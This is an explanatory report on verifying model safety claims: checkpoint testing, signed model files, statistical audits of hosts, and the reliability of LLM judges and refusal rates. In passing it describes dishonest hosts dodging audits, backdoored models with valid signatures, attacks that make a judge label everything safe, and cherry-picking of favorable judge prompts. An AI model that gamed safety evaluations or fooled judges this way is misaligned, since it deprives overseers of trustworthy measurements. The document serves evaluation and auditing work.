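Testing a snapshot is much better than no outside testing, and it gives the developer time to fix what the testers find. But the results may not apply to the released model. Anthropic partly addressed this by reproducing the outside groups' early findings on both the snapshots and the final version of Sonnet 4.5, though the developer was then making the comparison itself. xAI's statement is the most reassuring in the table, but the company made it in its own answer to a survey and did not name its outside testers.

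OpenAI's publication terms make the versions harder to compare. After GPT-5's release, outside testers could freely publish results from tests they had run independently on the deployed model, but they needed OpenAI's approval to publish results from before the release. Readers may therefore see only the final model's scores and be unable to tell how much the model changed after most of the testing.

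A model can change a great deal between versions, as GPT-6.2 Astra did between the first version SecureBio received and the update. A report based only on the first version would have made the product look much worse than it was. A late change could also weaken a model's refusals after the testers have finished, so a developer should rerun at least the main safety tests on the final checkpoint and state which checkpoint produced each result.

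### What a hash and a signature can prove

A deployer that downloads a model can at least check that it has the right files by comparing their hashes, usually SHA-256, with those the developer published. But an attacker who can replace a file on a download page can often replace the hash next to it too.

A digital signature protects against that attack. The developer signs the hash with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. An attacker would have to steal the private key or trick the deployer into trusting the wrong public key.

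A model usually comes as a folder, so signing one file of weights is not enough. The folder also holds settings and a chat template, which lays out messages in the form the model expects. In 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published a standard for signing the whole folder. Software computes a hash for every file, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest. The signature is a separate file, so developers can sign a model without altering it. They can use their own keys or Sigstore, a free service that ties each signature to an online identity and records it in a public log.

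These checks would not have exposed the Llama 4 mismatch. The Maverick files on Hugging Face were Meta's, so a correct signature on them would have passed. Outsiders lacked a hash of the version that scored 1417. If Meta had published one beside the score, anyone who had downloaded the files could have seen within minutes that the two versions differed. Even then, they would have had to trust that the hash came from the version Meta put on LMArena. Secure hardware, the subject of a later section, is meant to remove the need for that trust.

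*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes attaching more of the developer's claims to the files. The developer would sign a record of how it made the model, including the datasets, training code, software versions and random seeds. A second signed record would cover the release: the file format, any code packaged with the model, the results of security scans and a summary of basic tests. Both records would contain the model's hash, so nobody could attach them to a different model.

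Before a company trained or deployed the model, an automatic gate would check the records and scan the files, then allow, quarantine or block the model. Tan and colleagues describe a team that downloads a model with no identified signer, in a format that can run hidden code when the model loads. The gate quarantines the model and lists what is missing. If the company opens the model in a sealed test environment and it tries to contact an outside server, the gate can block the model. The gate does not automatically reject unsigned models, which is sensible because many developers do not yet sign theirs.

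The proposal is a four-page position paper with a plan for experiments and no results. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that the gate cannot reliably find a backdoor, since a backdoored model can have valid signatures. The test summary in their release record covers only basic checks, but a developer could add the model's harmful-response rate, along with the judge and settings used to measure it. A signature would show who reported that rate and for which files, which would help a deployer or regulator hold the developer to the claim, though it would not prove the rate was accurate.

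### Comparing a host's answers with the real model's

Companies that use a model through a host, a business that runs it and sells access online, never receive a file to check. A host can save money by quantizing the model or substituting a smaller one, and can change the settings without telling anyone. CAISI avoided this problem with GLM-5.2 by running the weights itself. A customer without the hardware to do that can only examine the model's answers.

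*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats this as the standard statistical problem of deciding whether two samples come from the same distribution. The tester sends the same prompts to the host and to a reference copy of the model, several times each and at the same temperature. A model that chooses words partly by chance will rarely give the same answer twice, so the test compares patterns across many answers.

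The test first needs a measure of similarity, k(a, b). If answers a and b respond to the same prompt, k is the number of positions at which they have the same token, a word or piece of a word. If they respond to different prompts, k is zero. The distance between the reference P and the host Q, called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), is then

MMD(P, Q) = E[k(p, p′)] + E[k(q, q′)] − 2E[k(p, q)]

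Here p and p′ are two separate answers from the reference, q and q′ are two from the host, and E is the average over all such pairs. The paper also rescales k, which does not affect the reasoning.

Suppose two reference answers to the same prompt agree at 12 of 50 positions on average, and so do two of the host's answers. The test adds these two averages and subtracts twice the average agreement between a reference answer and a host answer. If the host runs the same model, that agreement should also be about 12, which gives 12 + 12 − 24 = 0. If it is only 9, the result is 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. To find out how often chance would produce a result of 6 or more, the tester repeatedly draws two samples from the reference alone and computes the same statistic. If fewer than 5% of the results are that large, the test flags the host.

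The power of a test is its chance of detecting a real difference. Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts, with an average of ten answers per prompt and up to 50 tokens per answer, and their test had a median power of 77.4% across quantized and watermarked versions of five models. A watermark is a slight bias in word choice that makes the text traceable. The test was much worse at detecting that a model's weights were stored in 16 bits instead of 32, a change that many hosts consider acceptable.

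The most relevant result for safety claims is that the test can detect further training. Gao and colleagues trained a small Llama model on 1,000 examples of computer code and tested it with prompts from Wikipedia. After only 42 training steps, the test caught the change more than half the time. When they compared entirely different models, it caught every swap except some within the Llama family, which it caught about 75% of the time. A host that replaced a model with a close relative could therefore have about a one-in-four chance of passing a single test.

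Gao and colleagues then tested 31 services through which nine hosts sold access to four Llama models in the summer of 2024. They flagged a service only if its answers differed from those of both the full-precision and 16-bit versions, and they used a stricter threshold of 1%. The test flagged 11 of the 31 services, when fewer than one would be expected by chance. All of Perplexity's services failed, and the answers from its smallest Llama model were about as far from the reference as those of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Each audit cost less than a dollar in access fees.

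All of Together AI's services passed. Percy Liang, one of the paper's three authors, co-founded Together AI, and the paper discloses this conflict of interest. Gao and colleagues published their code and data, so others can repeat the analysis.

A host can fail the test without being dishonest or worse, for example because it added a good safety filter. On a coding benchmark, the size of the MMD explained only about 39% of the variation in how far accuracy differed. A pass does not prove that two models are the same, because the MMD can be zero for models that differ in ways the similarity measure misses. A host could also weaken a model's refusals without much effect on how it continues Wikipedia articles, so a deployer worried about safety would need to include harmful requests in the test prompts.

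### Tests for dishonest hosts

A dishonest host might try to recognise the test and send those requests to the genuine model. Model Equality Testing is vulnerable to this because it repeats the same questions. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that looks more like ordinary use. The tester runs the genuine model locally, scores many of its answers to a prompt and checks where the host's answer ranks among them. Over many prompts, the ranks should be spread evenly if the host runs the same model. In experiments that included quantized models and models given harmful further training, the method usually detected more changes than earlier tests with the same number of questions.

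Both methods require a trustworthy source of reference answers, which for a closed model has to be the developer's own service. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) uses that service to check "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers of access to models such as GPT-5. The study applied Model Equality Testing to three resellers and included two sets of harmful requests among its prompts. On mathematics and science questions, the answers from one reseller's GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini differed statistically from OpenAI's. A second method, which identifies models by characteristic features of their answers, also suggested a difference.

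*KBF* (2026) identifies models by their answers to questions near the limit of their knowledge. Across 16 commercial services, it detected all 155 substitutions that would have made financial sense for a reseller. It also raised no false alarms in 16 checks of genuine models, though with so few checks the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. The method should work well when a reseller swaps an expensive model for a cheap one. It is less likely to detect that someone has trained a model to stop refusing requests, because that training can leave the model's knowledge almost unchanged.

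### Moonshot's checks on hosts of Kimi

Moonshot AI has a commercial reason to check the hosts of its open-weight Kimi models, since users may blame the model for a host's mistakes. Its *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends 4,000 requests to each host and to Moonshot's own service. It looks at tool calls, in which a model asks another program to do something such as search the web. It checks whether the host's model calls a tool on the same requests as Moonshot's does, and whether the calls follow the required format.

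In November 2025, all of Kimi K2 Thinking's tool calls on Moonshot's service had the right format. Among the other hosts, the share ranged from 83% to 100%. Agreement on when to call a tool was harder to judge, because even Moonshot's service scored only 76% against its own earlier answers, on a measure that combines missed and unnecessary calls. Moonshot therefore set the passing mark at 73%. Two hosts fell below it, one by less than a point.

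Poor results often come from set-up mistakes. When Moonshot tested an earlier Kimi model on vLLM, free software that many hosts use to run models, only 76% of the tool calls had the right format, even though there was no outside host that could have cheated. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, an engineer's account of tracking down such failures, recommends versions of Kimi K2 with updated chat templates. A deployer with the right weights and an old template could therefore get much worse results than advertised. This is a good reason to sign the whole folder, although a signature on an out-of-date folder would still be valid.

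In April 2026, Moonshot released a broader set of checks with its Kimi K2.6 model. Moonshot's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* reports that many of the odd benchmark scores users reported came from wrong settings for temperature and similar options. The new software checks those settings first, then tests image reading, long mathematical answers, tool calls and coding. The full set takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight processors each. Moonshot plans to publish the hosts' results, and it gives hosts early access to new models so they can fix problems before launch.

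Moonshot competes with these hosts and uses its own service as the standard, so an independent tester would be better placed to rank them. The checks also don't measure refusals, which is a larger problem for safety. A host could pass every check while running a version of Kimi that answers harmful requests Moonshot's version would refuse. A deployer could test for this by sending the same harmful requests to the host and to a rented machine running the original weights, then comparing how often each refuses.

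## HarmBench scored with twelve judge prompts

Rewording the prompt given to an LLM judge can change a model's safety score by 20 percentage points, even though the model's answers stay the same.

The best evidence for this comes from *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), a public benchmark of 510 requests that most people would not want a public model to fulfil. Of the 400 requests for text-only models, 200 stand alone, 100 come with background text, such as a profile of a person the user wants to mislead, and 100 ask for copyrighted books or lyrics.

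The model answers each request at temperature zero, stopping after 512 tokens. A judge then reads the request and the answer and returns c = 1 if the answer is harmful or c = 0 if it is not. The score is the average:

harmful-response rate = (c₁ + c₂ + … + c₄₀₀) / 400

If the judge flags 30 of 400 answers, the rate is 7.5%. When testers disguise the requests with a jailbreak, the same calculation gives an attack success rate.

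Mazeika and colleagues built their own judge for the 300 requests that do not involve copyright. People labelled about 600 answers, and the team adjusted GPT-4's instructions until its labels agreed well with the human labels. The team then trained a smaller model, Llama 2 13B, to imitate GPT-4. This judge agreed with the human majority on 93.2% of the answers, compared with about 67% for Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta. The 93.2% is probably a little too high, because the team had used the same human labels to adjust GPT-4's instructions.

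HarmBench counts an answer as harmful if the model clearly tried to do what was asked. Malicious code therefore counts even if it has errors, and an answer still counts if it includes a warning. Vague or very short answers do not count. Copyright requests have a stricter test with no LLM judge. Software compares hashes of passages in the answer with hashes of the original work, so only a near-copy counts. Mazeika and colleagues chose this method because a judge cannot easily tell a failed attempt to reproduce a song from a new song in the same style.

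### The same answers under twelve prompts

In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) changed only the judge's prompt. Six models answered the 400 requests once each at temperature zero, so the experiment doesn't measure variation between repeated answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then labelled every answer once with each of the twelve prompts, producing about 28,800 labels.

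All twelve prompts define a harmful answer as one with specific, actionable information that enables the requested behaviour. Six tell the judge to break the answer into separate claims and check each one, and six ask for a single overall verdict. Within each group, half give the judge an expert persona and the rest only describe the task. Zhang wrote three wordings for each of the four combinations.

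The table shows the lowest and highest harmful-response rates for each model. The last column shows the largest change from rewording the judge prompt while keeping the judge's method and persona fixed. Some differences are off by a tenth because of rounding.

| Model | Lowest rate | Highest rate | Difference (points) | From rewording alone (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% | 37.5% | 24.2 | 20.1 |
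| GLM-5 | 7.9% | 26.6% | 18.6 | 14.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8% | 21.9% | 17.1 | 13.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 17.7% | 13.8 | 10.7 |
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0% | 4.2% | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% | 5.2% | 2.1 | 2.1 |

If a regulator required a rate below 20%, DeepSeek V3 would pass with three of the twelve judge prompts. GPT-4.1 would pass with all twelve.

The wordings that produced these differences look interchangeable. The judge flagged 21.1% of DeepSeek's answers when its prompt began "Evaluate AI model responses for harmful content using claim-level decomposition", and 35.1% when it began "Decompose and evaluate AI responses for harmful content at the claim level". Zhang's appendix includes only these opening instructions, not the messages that presented each answer to the judge, so differences in those messages may have contributed. A developer could mislead readers by trying several prompts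 and publishing the most favorable score, even if it described the method truthfully.

The experiment has two weaknesses, though neither is likely to explain a 24-point difference on identical answers. The judge, Sonnet 4.6, was also one of the six models tested, so it graded its own answers. Zhang also discarded the 4.6% of labels that came back in an unreadable format and reports, based on a check, that this made little difference, but the figures in that check appear to come from a second experiment.

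### Rankings and copyright

The models' ranking changed much less between prompts than their scores did. DeepSeek V3 had the highest rate with every prompt. MiniMax M2 had the lowest with eleven prompts and tied with GPT-4.1 for lowest with the other. Zhang measures agreement between rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings match and −1 when one reverses the other. The average was 0.89. Six models form 15 pairs, so the rankings from two prompts differed, on average, in the order of fewer than one pair.

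Zhang also estimated how much the rankings depended on which requests were used, by drawing 1,000 new sets of requests from the original 400, with repeats allowed. In 83.6% of the sets, at least two judge prompts ranked GLM-5 and Sonnet 4.6 differently on safety. The same happened with Kimi K2.5 and Sonnet 4.6 in 67.9% of the sets. These percentages somewhat exaggerate the instability, since a set counts even if only one of the twelve prompts gives a different ranking. On the original requests, Kimi did better than Sonnet with eleven of the twelve prompts.

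Zhang describes both ends of the ranking as stable, with reversals in at most 1% of the sets. That is true of DeepSeek V3, but Zhang's table shows GPT-4.1 and MiniMax M2 changing places in 51.5% of the sets. A deployer could therefore rely on the finding that DeepSeek V3 gave the most answers the judge labeled harmful, but should not use scores from a single judge prompt to choose between two models a few points apart.

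Most of the change in the scores came from copyright requests. Averaged over the six models, the rate for these requests changed by 39.6 points between the most lenient prompt and the strictest. They make up a quarter of the benchmark, so they could account for about 10 of the roughly 12 points by which the average overall score changed. The rate for the other 300 requests could have changed by at most about 3.5 points on average. This breakdown is approximate because Zhang's category averages do not quite add up to the overall rates.

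This partly results from using an LLM judge where HarmBench deliberately avoids one. "Actionable information" is also an odd test for song lyrics, and different prompt wordings may have changed how the judge applied it. The pharmacy company from the first section would care more about the category for chemical and biological weapons and drugs. The rate there varied by 4.3 points, much less than for copyright but still large compared with an average of 5.5%. The rate for harassment did not vary, because the judge never flagged an answer in that category.

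Zhang's second experiment divided the twelve prompts among three judge models. GLM-5 flagged 14.2% of answers, compared with 8.6% for MiniMax M2 and 7.9% for Sonnet 4.6. GLM-5's rate was highest because Zhang had given it the four prompts that were generally strictest in the main experiment. Sonnet flagged about 17% of answers with those prompts, so GLM-5 was more lenient than Sonnet. MiniMax was also more lenient than Sonnet, by about three percentage points, when both used the same prompts.

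None of this shows which prompt is right. The prompt that gave DeepSeek 13.3% may have missed many harmful answers, the one that gave 37.5% may have flagged many harmless ones, or both. Averaging the twelve scores would not help if most of the prompts made the same mistake. Zhang had no human labels for the answers and says they would be needed to settle which prompt is right.

### Comparing judges with people

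In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) compared judges with 6,642 human labels they collected on answers from open-weight models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 32B, under several attacks. They argue that developers check a judge on one kind of answer and then use it on others. Models write differently, attacks can distort their answers, and what counts as harm is harder to say for some requests than for others.

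The judges did badly. HarmBench's own judge agreed with people on only 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers to requests with no attack, and on 58% of the answers from a larger Gemma model. Another judge, JailJudge, gives each answer a score, which should be higher for harmful answers than for harmless ones. Given one harmful and one harmless answer from Llama, it scored the harmful one higher between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the attack, while guessing would be right half the time. Choosing a different cut-off for calling an answer harmful would therefore not have fixed it.

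These results are far below the 93.2% that Mazeika and colleagues reported, partly because of how the answers were chosen. Schwinn and colleagues kept only the answers that a judge called StrongREJECT flagged as harmful, which removed most of the plain refusals. Refusals are easy to label, so the same judges would probably agree with people more often in an ordinary safety test that includes many of them. People also never read the answers that StrongREJECT did not flag, so the study provides little evidence of how much harm judges miss.

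The study is more informative about false alarms, which matter a lot when an attacker can try repeatedly. Testers usually count an attack as successful if the judge flags any answer. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 5% of harmless answers. If its mistakes are independent, it has a 92% chance of flagging at least one of 50 harmless answers, and the tester would report a successful attack even though every answer was harmless. In one comparison, best-of-N, an attack that relies on many attempts, had the highest success rate before the researchers corrected for false alarms and the lowest afterward.

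Schwinn and colleagues recommend collecting several flagged answers to a request before declaring that an attack worked. Their new dataset ReliableBench contains the 41 requests on which judges were most accurate. Average accuracy on these requests is 70%, up from a starting point that the paper gives as 57% in the text and 53% in a caption. That is still poor, and leaving out hard-to-judge requests may also leave out some of the harms a deployer most needs to know about. Their second dataset, JudgeStressTest, collects 971 answers on which at most one judge agreed with people, so that developers can see where a new judge fails.

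Using several judges did not solve the problem, because on some requests nearly all of them gave the same wrong verdict. *SURE* (2026), which proposes a procedure for reviewing model updates, found a similar problem when it compared 12 judge set-ups on ten pairs of models. The number of set-ups that would have blocked the release ranged from zero to 11, depending on the pair. Five people then labelled 300 cases, and their labels showed that some set-ups gave stable results that carried little information about harm.

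*Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on harmful answers that judges miss. Small changes in the style of answers, which left their harmfulness unchanged, raised the share of harmful answers a judge missed by up to 24 percentage points. Deliberate attacks on one judge made it label every answer safe. A developer might therefore see a lower harmful-response rate after an update only because the new model writes in a style that the judge handles badly.

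### Correcting a score for the judge's mistakes

A tester can correct the score if people have labelled a sample of the answers. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses a 1978 formula that epidemiologists developed for medical screening. The formula requires the judge's sensitivity (the share of harmful answers it flags) and its specificity (the share of harmless answers it passes).

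Let θ be the true harmful-response rate, s the sensitivity and t the specificity. The judge flags a share s of the harmful answers and, by mistake, a share 1 − t of the harmless ones, so the observed rate p is

p = θs + (1 − θ)(1 − t)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + t − 1) / (s + t − 1)

Suppose the judge flags 20% of a model's answers, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 85%. The estimated true rate of harmful answers is (0.20 + 0.85 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.85 − 1) = 0.05 / 0.75, or about 6.7%. Out of 1,000 answers, about 67 would be harmful, and the judge would flag 60 of them. It would also flag 140 of the 933 harmless answers, so 140 of its 200 flags would be false alarms. With the same specificity, the judge would flag 15% of the answers from a model that never gave a harmful one.

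The estimate is very sensitive to the specificity. The next table keeps the observed rate at 20% and the sensitivity at 90%.

| Specificity | Estimated true rate |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0% |
| 85% | 6.7% |
| 90% | 12.5% |
| 95% | 17.6% |

If a tester corrected a new model's score using a specificity of 85% measured on an old model, but the judge's specificity on the new model was 90%, the corrected score would be about half the true rate. Using a specificity below 80% would give a negative score, which is a sign that at least one of the inputs is wrong.

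The human labels also add uncertainty. Suppose the tester measured the judge's error rates on 100 harmful and 100 harmless answers, and the 20% came from 1,000 test answers. Lee and colleagues' method then gives a 95% range from zero to about 15%. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from estimating specificity on only 100 harmless answers. With 1,000, the range shrinks to roughly 2% to 11%. If the tester could label only a fixed number of answers, under their rule the sample here would have about five harmless answers for every harmful one.

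The correction still works if the new model gives harmful answers more or less often than the model used to measure the judge's errors. But it assumes that the judge makes the same kinds of mistakes at the same rates on both models, and the results on model style and attacks give good reason to doubt that.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example where the assumption fails. The test used biology questions with known answers, so Fiedler could check the judges exactly. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but one judge's raw scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind. When Fiedler corrected both models' scores with one shared set of error rates, Gemma appeared to be 33 points behind, and the 95% range excluded zero. The correction increased the error because the judge was much less reliable on Gemma's answers than on Qwen's.

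Measuring the judge separately on each model avoided the confident wrong answer. One method that did this put Gemma ahead, but by too much. Fiedler recommends publishing s + t − 1 for each model, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. If this number is low, or clearly differs between two models, the tester should make a weaker claim. The experiment used questions with right and wrong answers rather than harmful requests, but the same arithmetic applies to a safety test.

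For the pharmacy company, whose model scored 2%, missed harm is a bigger worry than false alarms. A judge that wrongly flagged 15% of harmless answers could hardly have produced such a low score, so its specificity on this model must be about 98% or more. Its sensitivity could be almost anything, so people have to read some of the answers the judge passed. If they read 300 chosen at random and found nothing harmful, the share of harm among the passed answers would probably be below 1%.

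### What a developer must publish

To repeat the judging, an outsider needs the same requests and the model's original answers. Testing the model again with new answers is also worthwhile, but any change in the score could then come from the answers or the judge. The developer should also state the maximum answer length. Mazeika and colleagues found that this limit alone could change attack success rates by up to 30% under an older scoring method that searched for set phrases.

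The developer must name the exact version of the judge model and publish its whole prompt, including the message that presents each answer. The outsider also needs to know the judge's temperature, the rule for turning its output into a label, and how the developer counted outputs that the software could not read. Counting them as harmless, for example, would lower the score.

The judge model has to remain available for outsiders to reproduce its labels. Anyone can download HarmBench's judges from the Center for AI Safety's *Classifiers for red teaming evaluation in HarmBench*, so their labels will be reproducible for as long as people keep copies. Zhang's judge was a closed model on Amazon's cloud service, which Anthropic could withdraw. A closed judge may well be more accurate than one built on Llama 2, so a developer could reasonably use it for the main score and publish a second score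 from an open judge that outsiders can run.

Repeating the judging shows only that the developer reported the judge's labels correctly. To check whether those labels are right, outsiders need a sample of the tested model's own answers that people have labelled, including some answers the judge passed. The developer should publish the instructions those people followed, how often they disagreed, and the counts used to calculate the judge's sensitivity and specificity. It should also report the raw score next to any corrected one and break the results down by type of harm, so that a pharmacy chain, for example, can leave out the results for song lyrics.

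Developers could also run several reasonable judge prompts and report the range of scores. This takes little extra computation because the model does not have to answer again. The *Judge Reliability Harness*, free software from the research organisation RAND, automates a related check. It changes the format, wording or length of answers and tests whether the judge's scores change when they should not. In preliminary tests of four judges, none was reliable across all the settings.

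Publishing a full set of answers would sometimes be dangerous, because the answers could include working instructions for making a weapon. A developer can instead give those answers privately to a government institute or a contracted auditor, who could rerun the judge and have experts label a sample. The developer can still publish the judge's prompt and error rates, which contain no such instructions.

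## The same harmful requests under twenty sampling settings

In the experiment with twelve judge prompts, each model answered each request only once. A model that refuses a harmful request the first time may comply the next time. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) measured how often this happens.

Larsen gave four small open-weight models 876 harmful requests from HarmBench and a similar collection, AdvBench, without adding any jailbreaks. Each model answered every request at four temperatures (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0) with five seeds at each, for a total of twenty settings and 70,080 answers across the four models. An LLM judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled each answer as a refusal, a partial answer with warnings, or full compliance.

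Between 18% and 28% of the requests, depending on the model, received more than one label across the twenty settings.

| Model | Changed label across all 20 settings | Changed across 5 seeds at temperature 0 | Changed across 5 seeds at temperature 1.0 | Answers that were refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 18.4% | 4.9% | 12.6% | 78.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 9.2% | 22.8% | 81.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.3% | 5.1% | 23.6% | 79.3% |
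| Qwen 3 8B | 27.7% | 12.0% | 18.4% | 92.5% |

A request counts as changed if even one of its twenty labels differs from the others, so a tester who tried a hundred settings would probably find more changed requests.

Larsen's Safety Stability Index takes account of how often the labels agree. It is the share of a request's answers that have the most common label:

SSI = (number of answers with the most common label) / (total number of answers)

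One request for harmful instructions got 9 partial answers, 8 compliant ones and 3 refusals. The most common label covers 9 of the 20 answers, so the request's index is 0.45. Larsen calls a request unstable if its index is below 0.8, meaning fewer than 16 of its 20 answers share a label. By that standard, 6.7% of requests were unstable for Gemma and 12.0% for Qwen 2.5.

The results depend heavily on how partial answers are counted. If they count as compliance, the same request has 17 compliant answers and an index of 0.85, so it is stable. If they count as refusals, it has 12 refusals and an index of 0.60. Across the four models, an average of 24.9% of requests changed label when partial answers were a third category. With only two categories, the average was 17.8% or 11.4%, depending on which category included the partial answers.

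A model can have a high index and still be unsafe, because a model that complied all twenty times would score 1, the same as one that always refused. Gemma was the most stable of the four but refused least often, while Qwen 3 8B refused most often and changed label on the most requests. Developers should therefore publish the number of answers with each label as well as the index.

Much of the instability came from copyright requests, which also caused most of the disagreement between judge prompts in Zhang's experiment. Larsen used keywords to sort the requests by topic and found that 89% of those about copyright were unstable, compared with 22% of those about hacking and none of the 15 about self-harm. A deployer that cares little about copyright should look at the other categories separately.

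### Chance, rounding and the judge

Some of the variation comes from sampling, the random choice of each word. Across five seeds, an average of 7.8% of requests changed label at temperature 0, and 19.4% did at temperature 1.0. The models fully complied least often at temperature 1.0 (3.0%), perhaps because their answers were less coherent.

At temperature zero, Llama gave five identical answers to only 73.4% of the requests, and Qwen 2.5 to only 17.6%, even though the seed should make no difference at that setting.

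*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 essay from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, traces this problem to rounding. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000 + 4 + 4. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000 both times and ends with 1,000. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

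A server usually processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. The probabilities of the next word therefore change very slightly depending on how busy the server is. If two words are almost tied, this change can affect which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ.

Thinking Machines Lab sent the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 distinct answers. All 1,000 matched for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". After the lab changed the software so that batch size no longer affected the model's arithmetic, all 1,000 answers were identical. Fixing the seed would not have made them identical because, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out,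 a seed controls only the random choice of tokens.

When a rerun changes the wording of an answer, the safety label often stays the same. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) reran small models at temperature zero and got identical text for only 12–58% of the answers, but just 1.0–4.3% of the refusal labels changed. Most of these changes cancelled out, and the reported refusal rates for harmful requests moved by at most two percentage points. An outsider whose rerun produces different text but nearly the same score therefore has little reason to suspect the developer.

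The judge also adds noise, because Larsen ran it, Claude 3.5 Haiku, at its default temperature of 1.0, where it can label the same text differently each time. At temperature zero, Qwen 2.5 gave the same answer all five times to each of 154 requests, but the judge gave mixed labels to nine of those sets. The judge alone therefore caused at least nine of Qwen's 81 label changes at that temperature. If it was equally inconsistent on the rest of Qwen's answers, it could have changed the label on about 50 requests. For Llama, only one of 643 identical sets got mixed labels.

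Larsen also had a second judge, Llama 3.1 70B, label the answers from two of the models. When Larsen kept only the answers both judges agreed on, the share of requests whose label changed fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. The remaining changes are good evidence that the models themselves were inconsistent, though both judges could have made some of the same mistakes. A tester can easily remove part of the judge's noise by giving identical answers the same label.

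### What exact repetition costs

Software that gives the same answer regardless of batch size is slower. In Thinking Machines Lab's test, 1,000 short answers from a small Qwen model took 26 seconds with ordinary software and 42 seconds with the lab's faster repeatable version. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that a repeatable mode slows SGLang, a free program for running models, by about 34% on average. In this mode, the same request and seed always produce the same answer, even above temperature zero.

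The slowdown can be much greater for large models. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that the usual repeatable method reduced the text a server produced per second by up to 74%. The paper's alternative reads each new prompt separately, then fills every batch with dummy entries to keep its size constant. It was 15–324% faster than the usual method. But the answers repeat exactly only on the same kind of hardware, with the same software versions and the same division of the model between processors, so a developer would have to publish those details along with the seed.

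Companies that rent access to a model may not be able to get exactly repeatable outputs. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a test in which one request that needed exact repetition cut the output speed of a batch of 11 by 56%. An outsider with the weights can more easily tolerate the slowdown, because a safety test has only a few hundred or a few thousand requests.

An outsider who repeats a test exactly can confirm that the developer's set-up produced the published answers. Repeating it does not make the score more representative, because a seed that happened to give a good score will give the same score again. To learn what users will experience, the outsider needs to try other seeds at the temperature the product uses.

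### How many answers a reviewer needs

Suppose a model answers one request harmfully 20% of the time. A single test has a 20% chance of revealing the problem, while ten independent tests have about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of revealing it at least once.

Larsen estimated how many answers a tester needs by drawing small samples from Llama 3.1 8B's answers and checking whether their most common label matched that of the full set. A single answer matched 98.7% of the time at temperature zero and 90.3% at temperature 1.0. For agreement above 97%, Larsen recommends one answer per request at temperature zero, three at low temperatures, five at 0.7 or above, and ten if the tester mixes temperatures.

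These numbers are best treated as minimums because the small samples came from the same five or twenty answers that Larsen used as the standard, which makes agreement look better than it would with fresh answers. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) has a similar weakness. It reports that, in a safety test on well-behaved models, the score from one run was typically 8.3 points away from the ten-run score on a 100-point scale. The score from nine runs was only 0.9 points away, but those nine runs were part of the ten.

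Larsen's method is also meant to find the most common label. For the request that gets a harmful answer 20% of the time, that label is "refusal", so a tester could follow the advice correctly and still count the request as safe.

A reviewer who wants the average harmful-response rate needs a margin of error. For an observed rate p on n independent requests, the usual 95% margin is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

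A 10% rate on 400 requests has a margin of 2.9 points, so the underlying rate is probably between 7% and 13%. This formula works badly near zero. With 2 harmful answers out of 100, it gives a range from −0.7% to 4.7%, and a negative rate is impossible. The Wilson interval avoids this problem:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For the same 2 in 100, it gives about 0.6% to 7%.

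A model can also pass every trial in a test and still have a substantial failure rate. If it fails 10% of the time, it has about a 4% chance (0.9³⁰) of getting through 30 independent trials without a failure. A clean result on a test as small as CAISI's set of 30 cyber requests would therefore be compatible with a failure rate of nearly 10%. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit on the rate after n trials without a failure is 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 clean trials, and below 0.1% about 3,000.

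Testers learn less about a model's overall rate of harmful answers from repeating requests than from adding new ones. Suppose a model always answers 40 of 400 requests harmfully and never answers the others harmfully. After twenty runs, the tester has 8,000 answers, and mistakenly treating these as independent gives a margin of error of 0.7 percentage points. But the repeated runs add no information about harmful requests outside the test, for which the margin is still about 3 points. The reviewer should first calculate a rate for each request, then base the margin on the number of requests.

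### Average rates and persistent users

Two models can give harmful answers at the same average rate and present very different risks. Suppose one model answers each of 100 requests harmfully 2% of the time, and another always answers two of them harmfully and never the other 98. Both average 2%, but a user who makes each request 50 times would get at least one harmful answer to about 64 of the 100 requests from the first model and to only two from the second.

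If pᵢ is the chance of a harmful answer to request i, the two figures are

average rate = average of pᵢ

at-least-once rate in K attempts = average of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)^K

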